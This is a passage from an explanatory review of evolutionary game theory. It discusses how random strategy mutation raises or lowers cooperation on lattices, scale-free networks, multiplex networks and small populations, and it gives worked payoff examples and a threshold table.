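In the repeated game, unlike the one-round game, mutation does not have to replace cooperators continually. If mutation stopped in a population of GTFT players, defectors could not invade, and cooperation would last until chance made the population too forgiving. Halving μ could therefore leave cooperation unchanged, increase it or end it, depending on where the population was relative to the suitable range, so a high level of cooperation is not enough to estimate the mutation rate.

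Tkadlec and colleagues cite the high exploration rates measured in the laboratory as a reason to study frequent mutation, but those rates are much higher than the ones that work best in their model. The switch rate at the end of the German experiment corresponds to a μ of about 0.27, well above 0.05. If people replaced whole strategies that often, the models would predict much less cooperation. However, the German players switched a single action towards four neighbours at once, whereas a mutation in the repeated game replaces the entire rule for responding to a partner. People may change such rules much less often than their actions, and the switch rates from the grid experiments don't show how often they do.

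## Lattices and networks, where mutation can reduce cooperation

Most of the models so far have assumed that individuals meet at random. On a lattice, individuals occupy a grid and meet and copy only their neighbours. Copying makes neighbours alike, so cooperators meet other cooperators more often than defectors do. The same happens on many other networks. Cooperators can then survive without mutation, and random strategy switches can destroy more cooperation than they create.

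### How a cluster survives

Martin Nowak and Robert May showed in 1992 that cooperators can persist on a grid by forming clusters. *Roles of mutation rate and co-existence of multiple strategy updating rules* (Takesue, 2019) uses a square lattice of 10,000 players, each with eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones. The payoffs are R = 1, P = S = 0 and a T between 1 and 2, and each player adds up its earnings from all eight games. Players copy by pairwise comparison with β = 10, so even small differences in earnings noticeably affect the chance of copying.

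Suppose T is 1.05 and a straight border separates a large cluster of cooperators from defectors. A cooperator on the border has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5, while a defector on the border has three and earns 3.15. Far from the border, cooperators earn 8 and defectors earn nothing. A defector that compares its payoff with that of a cooperator across the border therefore almost always copies the cooperator, and the cluster grows. A straight border advances into the defectors' territory as long as T is below 5/3.

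### What one random defector does

When a cooperator inside the cluster switches to defection at random, it has eight cooperating neighbours and earns 8.4. Each neighbour has lost one cooperating partner and earns 7. On average, one of the eight looks at the defector in each round and almost certainly copies it.

The defectors then begin to lower each other's payoffs. When four of them form a square block, each has only five cooperating neighbours and earns 5.25, while the cooperators around the block earn 6 or 7. Cooperators can then win back the lost places. If T is above 1.2, however, the defectors in the block earn more than most of the cooperators around it, and the block can keep growing.

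A random switch from defection to cooperation has much less effect than the opposite switch, which can lead several cooperators to defect. A lone cooperator among defectors earns nothing while each of its neighbours earns 1.05, so it almost certainly copies one of them in the next round.

At μ = 0.001, a cooperator inside a cluster has a 0.4% chance in each round that at least one neighbour has just randomly switched to defection. At μ = 0.1 the chance is 34%, so the cluster has no time to recover. Helbing and colleagues likewise conclude from their grid model with punishers that frequent mutation produces nearly well-mixed conditions.

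In Takesue's simulations, many players cooperated when T was close to 1 and mutation was rare. Cooperation fell as μ increased, and it rose again only when μ was so high that behaviour was nearly random.

Takesue also gave some players the aspiration rule described earlier, under which players switch when their own payoff falls below a target. Populations with many such players lost less cooperation to mutation, because defectors surrounded by defectors earned too little and went back to cooperating. Adding only a few of them to a population of copiers usually reduced cooperation, since their switches broke up clusters much as mutation does. But at μ = 0.1 and a low target of 0.1 per neighbour, mixed populations cooperated more than the weighted average of the two unmixed ones. A cooperator with this target and two cooperating neighbours almost never switches, so it is a reliable partner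 for the copiers around it.

### Full cooperation can be the most fragile state

Even very rare mutation can destroy cooperation if defectors had died out. *Hinderance of cooperation by individual solutions* (Takesue, 2025) adds a third option to the prisoner's dilemma. A player can pay for a private solution, such as moving away from a place threatened by climate change, which gives the player a fixed payoff σ per neighbour and does nothing for anyone else.

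In one case, T was 1.6, R was 1, P was 0, S was −0.16 and σ was 0.38, and each player had four neighbours. Without mutation, every simulation ended in full cooperation. Defectors surrounded by players with private solutions earned nothing and died out. Clusters of cooperators then expanded, because a cooperator on a straight border earned 2.84, while the player with a private solution across the border earned 1.52.

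Mutation reintroduced defectors inside the clusters, where a lone defector earned 6.4. As defection spread through a cluster, the remaining cooperators lost their partners. A cooperator with only one cooperating neighbour earned 0.52, less than the private solution, which eventually took over. Where cooperation had been complete without mutation, it dropped sharply at both μ = 0.0001 and μ = 0.00000001, in many cases from 100% to zero. At the lower rate, a lattice of a million players averages one random switch every hundred rounds.

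This extreme sensitivity depends on the third option, the private solution. Cooperators had won only because defectors were absent, as in the all-cooperating population of the replicator equation, and the private solution could replace both. In the two-action game on a lattice, cooperation declined more gradually as mutation increased.

### From two possible outcomes to one

In the simulations of well-connected leaders described earlier, frequent exploration removed the network's tipping point. In 2018, Genki Ichinose, Yoshiki Satotani and Hiroki Sayama asked how mutation affects such tipping points. They compared several kinds of network by adding mutation to the average gradient of selection, a measure that Pinheiro and others had developed. The original measure shows whether copying tends to raise or lower the fraction of cooperators from each starting fraction, averaged over the whole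 network.

They found that mutation harmed cooperation regardless of the payoffs, the fraction of cooperators or the network. Scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have many neighbours and most individuals have few, were the most vulnerable. On these networks, mutation replaced the two possible outcomes with a single mixture of cooperators and defectors.

A simple equation shows how two outcomes can become one. Suppose cooperators do better than defectors only when their fraction exceeds 0.6, and let

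dx/dt = x(1 − x)(x − 0.6) + (μ/2)(1 − 2x).

Without mutation, the population ends with no cooperators or with cooperators only. At μ = 0.05 the two stable levels are about 4% and 93%. As μ increases they move towards each other, and at μ = 0.1125 the upper one, now at 75%, merges with the tipping point and vanishes. A population that had been cooperating then falls to 10%, the only stable level left. Further increases in μ raise this level gradually towards one half. (The numbers are illustrative and do not describe a particular network.)

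Hubs are a likely reason that scale-free networks are vulnerable to mutation. A cooperating hub with many cooperating neighbours earns a lot, so others copy it. If it randomly switches to defection, it earns even more for a while, and many neighbours copy it before its income falls. The simulations of leaders fit this explanation, since cooperation did best when the most connected players stopped exploring before everyone else.

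Mutation raises cooperation where cooperators would otherwise die out, because random strategy switches keep about μ/2 of the population cooperating.

### How large the benefit must be

Simulations show what happens at particular payoffs, but for weak selection there are also exact conditions. Allen, Traulsen and colleagues (2012) derived them in *How mutation affects evolutionary games on graphs* for the donation game on networks where everyone has k neighbours and every position looks the same. At each step a random individual dies and its neighbours compete to fill its place, those with higher average payoffs having slightly better chances. With probability μ the newcomer's strategy is random.

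The key quantity is q, the probability that two neighbours inherited their strategies from a common ancestor with no mutation on the way. It is easiest to use on an infinite tree, a network without loops that resembles a large random network. A cooperator next to the empty place has, on average, q(k − 1) more cooperators among its other neighbours than a defector there has. This raises its average payoff by bq(k − 1)/k, while cooperating costs it c. Cooperation is therefore favoured if

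b/c > k/[(k − 1)q].

When mutation is extremely rare, q is 1/(k − 1) and the condition becomes b/c > k, a rule that Hisashi Ohtsuki and others had published in 2006. Mutation breaks lines of descent, which lowers q and raises the b/c required for cooperation. The table gives the smallest b/c at which cooperation is favoured, calculated from the exact formulas.

| μ | Square lattice, 4 neighbours | Tree, 4 neighbours | Tree, 8 neighbours |
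|---|---|---|---|
| almost 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.001 | 4.04 | 4.01 | 8.01 |
| 0.01 | 4.26 | 4.08 | 8.11 |
| 0.1 | 5.59 | 4.82 | 9.16 |
| 0.5 | 12.8 | 10.1 | 17.8 |

Rare mutation matters more on the lattice than on the tree. Without mutation, any two neighbours on an infinite lattice share a common ancestor, but that ancestor may have lived so long ago that even rare mutations often break the line of descent. On the lattice, q is 0.65 at μ = 0.001 and 0.54 at μ = 0.01.

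Cooperation also requires larger benefits in small populations. When mutation is extremely rare, the threshold for N individuals with k neighbours each is k(N − 2)/(N − 2k), which is 6 when N = 20 and k = 4.

Allen and colleagues' conditions agreed with their simulations on a 20 × 20 lattice and on random networks of 400 individuals with three neighbours each. The conditions depend on the order of events. If an individual first reproduces and its offspring then replaces a random neighbour, cooperation is not favoured at any mutation rate, because helping a neighbour makes it more likely that the neighbour's offspring will replace the helper. Allen and Nowak's *Games on graphs* extends the approach, again with mutation, to networks whose links differ in strength.

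### What "favoured" means

In these conditions, "favoured" means that cooperators make up more than half of the population on average over the long run. In a large well-mixed population with mutation, cooperators are never favoured, yet some are always present. On a lattice with b/c = 3 and μ = 0.01, they are not favoured either, but their average share is only slightly below one half because selection is weak.

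The conditions also give no precise predictions for strong selection. The German laboratory players had four neighbours and b/c = 3, which is below the threshold even without mutation, and fixed neighbours gave them no advantage. This result agrees with the model but supports it only weakly, because people don't follow the model's update rule.

### Games that change and networks with layers

*Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) models neighbours who play a more rewarding donation game after they have both cooperated and a less rewarding one otherwise. Cooperation is favoured if a single cooperator takes over more often than it would by chance. On a scale-free network without mutation, a single unchanging game favoured cooperation only if the benefit b exceeded about 9.92 times the cost c. If mutual cooperation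 raised the benefit by c, a benefit of 6.84c in the more rewarding game was enough.

Part of this gain arises because the dilemma itself changes. With benefits b₁ after mutual cooperation and b₂ otherwise, T becomes b₂ and R becomes b₁ − c. If b₁ − b₂ equals c, R equals T, so defecting against a cooperator no longer gives a higher payoff than cooperating.

With mutation, no strategy takes over permanently, so Zhang and colleagues ask whether cooperation averages more than one half. In the snowdrift game, changing games had made cooperation harder without mutation, but once mutation is included, the benefit in the less rewarding game no longer affects whether cooperation passes that threshold.

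In *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex interaction networks*, Chen, Chen and Fu (2026) give each individual two traits, such as blood type and hair colour. Individuals play one game with those who share their first trait and another with those who share their second, which gives the network two layers. Unlike individuals on a lattice, they can adopt strategies from anyone in the population. Under weak selection, the condition for cooperation in each layer depends only on the payoffs in that layer, the number of possible types and the mutation rates of strategies and types.

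For 100 individuals with ten possible types, where 2% of offspring receive a random type, their formula gives a required b/c of 2.25 when strategies hardly ever mutate, 3.0 when μ is 0.01 and 9.2 when μ is 0.1. More types make cooperation easier, because cooperators can gather in a type that defectors have not yet reached.

### Small networks, where mutation prevents chance losses

Clusters that sustain cooperators in a large network can fail to do so in a small one, because chance eventually eliminates one strategy. Hatzopoulos and Jensen (2007), in *The prisoners dilemma on a stochastic non-growth network evolution model*, studied a network of constant size whose members change. At each step, a random individual dies and its links disappear. Two random individuals compare total payoffs, and the one with the higher total has an offspring, which links to its parent and to some randomly chosen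 others. The payoffs satisfy T > R > P = S = 0.

The link to the parent protects cooperators, since a cooperator's offspring also cooperates. If each newcomer also forms m random links on average, the two strategies earn the same in a large network when the fraction of cooperators is R/[(T − R)m]. In the simulations, cooperators took over when m was below 5 and coexisted with defectors when m was above 5. With 2,000 individuals, about 52% cooperated at m = 10 and 25% at m = 20.

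Without mutation, a population of only 100 individuals always ended up all-cooperating or all-defecting. When each offspring had a 1% chance of having the opposite strategy, which corresponds to μ = 0.02, both strategies persisted. Mutation prevented either strategy from being lost, while the parental links determined how common each one was.

Hatzopoulos and Jensen also calculate that mutation slightly lowers the cooperators' share, from 44.5% to 43.4% at m = 10 and n = 100. A mutant defector with a cooperating parent can exploit the parental link, whereas a mutant cooperator with a defecting parent gains nothing from it. Their formula counts only this change in payoffs, not the direct inflow of mutants, so it may overstate the loss when cooperators are in the minority.

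By preventing strategies from dying out by chance, mutation can reduce cooperation as well as preserve it. Shen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Mutation mitigates finite-size effects in spatial evolutionary games*, studied a public goods game on a lattice of 200 × 200 players, who could cooperate, defect or stay out as loners. When the multiplier was 2.02, defectors died out by chance and cooperators took over. On a lattice of four million players with the same multiplier, all three strategies persisted. A mutation rate of one in a million, or about one random switch every 25 rounds, returned defectors to the small lattice and brought the shares of the three strategies close to those on the large one. At a multiplier of 4.6, the small lattice lost its loners instead, and mutation restored them.

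On the 200 × 200 lattice with a multiplier of 2.02, mutation worked only at rates between about 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁴. Lower rates brought lost strategies back too seldom, and at higher rates mutation itself changed the outcome. In a game with eight strategies, Shen and colleagues found no suitable rate for a lattice of 50 × 50 players. Mutation can therefore make small simulations resemble large ones with little computation, but only if one checks several rates and lattice sizes.

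### Does mutation pull cooperation towards one half?

The results for two strategies suggest that mutation roughly pulls cooperation towards one half. It raises cooperation from zero in a large well-mixed population and lowers it where clusters would otherwise keep it high.

Chen and colleagues simulated three prisoner's dilemmas that test this rule. In a mild dilemma (T = 16, R = 15, P = 1, S = 0), cooperation started above one half and fell towards it as μ increased. With the textbook payoffs, it started below one half and rose. With T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, it fell at first and then rose. The three cases also differed in the number of types and how often they mutated, so the payoffs alone may not explain the contrast.

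A simple pull towards one half does not explain the case where cooperation falls and then rises as μ increases. Chen and colleagues' formula with 15 types gives average cooperation above one half when μ is below about 0.02 and below one half when μ is higher. Similarly, on Allen and colleagues' lattice with b/c = 5, cooperation is favoured at μ = 0.01, where the threshold b/c is 4.26, but not at μ = 0.1, where it is 5.59.

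This happens because mutation has two effects. It replaces strategies with random ones, which by itself moves cooperation towards one half, and it breaks up groups of cooperators, which weakens the advantage they get from meeting each other. The second effect can push cooperation below one half before random choice brings it back up. Cooperation followed the same sequence under stronger selection on Takesue's lattice, where it rose again only when behaviour was almost random.

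Mutation also pushes cooperation towards a level other than one half when random switches favour one action, as they did for the two individual learners with different costs. *Evolutionary Dynamics Based on Reputation in Networked Populations with Game Transitions* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) includes such biased mutation in a network model with reputations.

With more than two strategies, the rule often fails. In the game with private solutions, rare mutation reduced cooperation from 100% to zero, far below the one third that random choice among three strategies would give. On the grids with signals described earlier, exploration at about μ = 0.001 raised cooperation by reintroducing conditional cooperators.

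Mutation can also raise cooperation when there are only two strategies. In the simulations of leaders, constant exploration mainly by less connected players raised cooperation at intermediate β. Kabir, Islam and Nijhum (2023) report in *Exploring the performance of volatile mutations on evolutionary game dynamics* that mutation can promote cooperation on lattices and scale-free networks. In their network simulations, however, individuals never change strategy again after mutating once. A permanent cooperator can support its neighbours indefinitely, as the easily satisfied players on Takesue's lattice do, so this result provides little evidence about the effects of reversible mutation.
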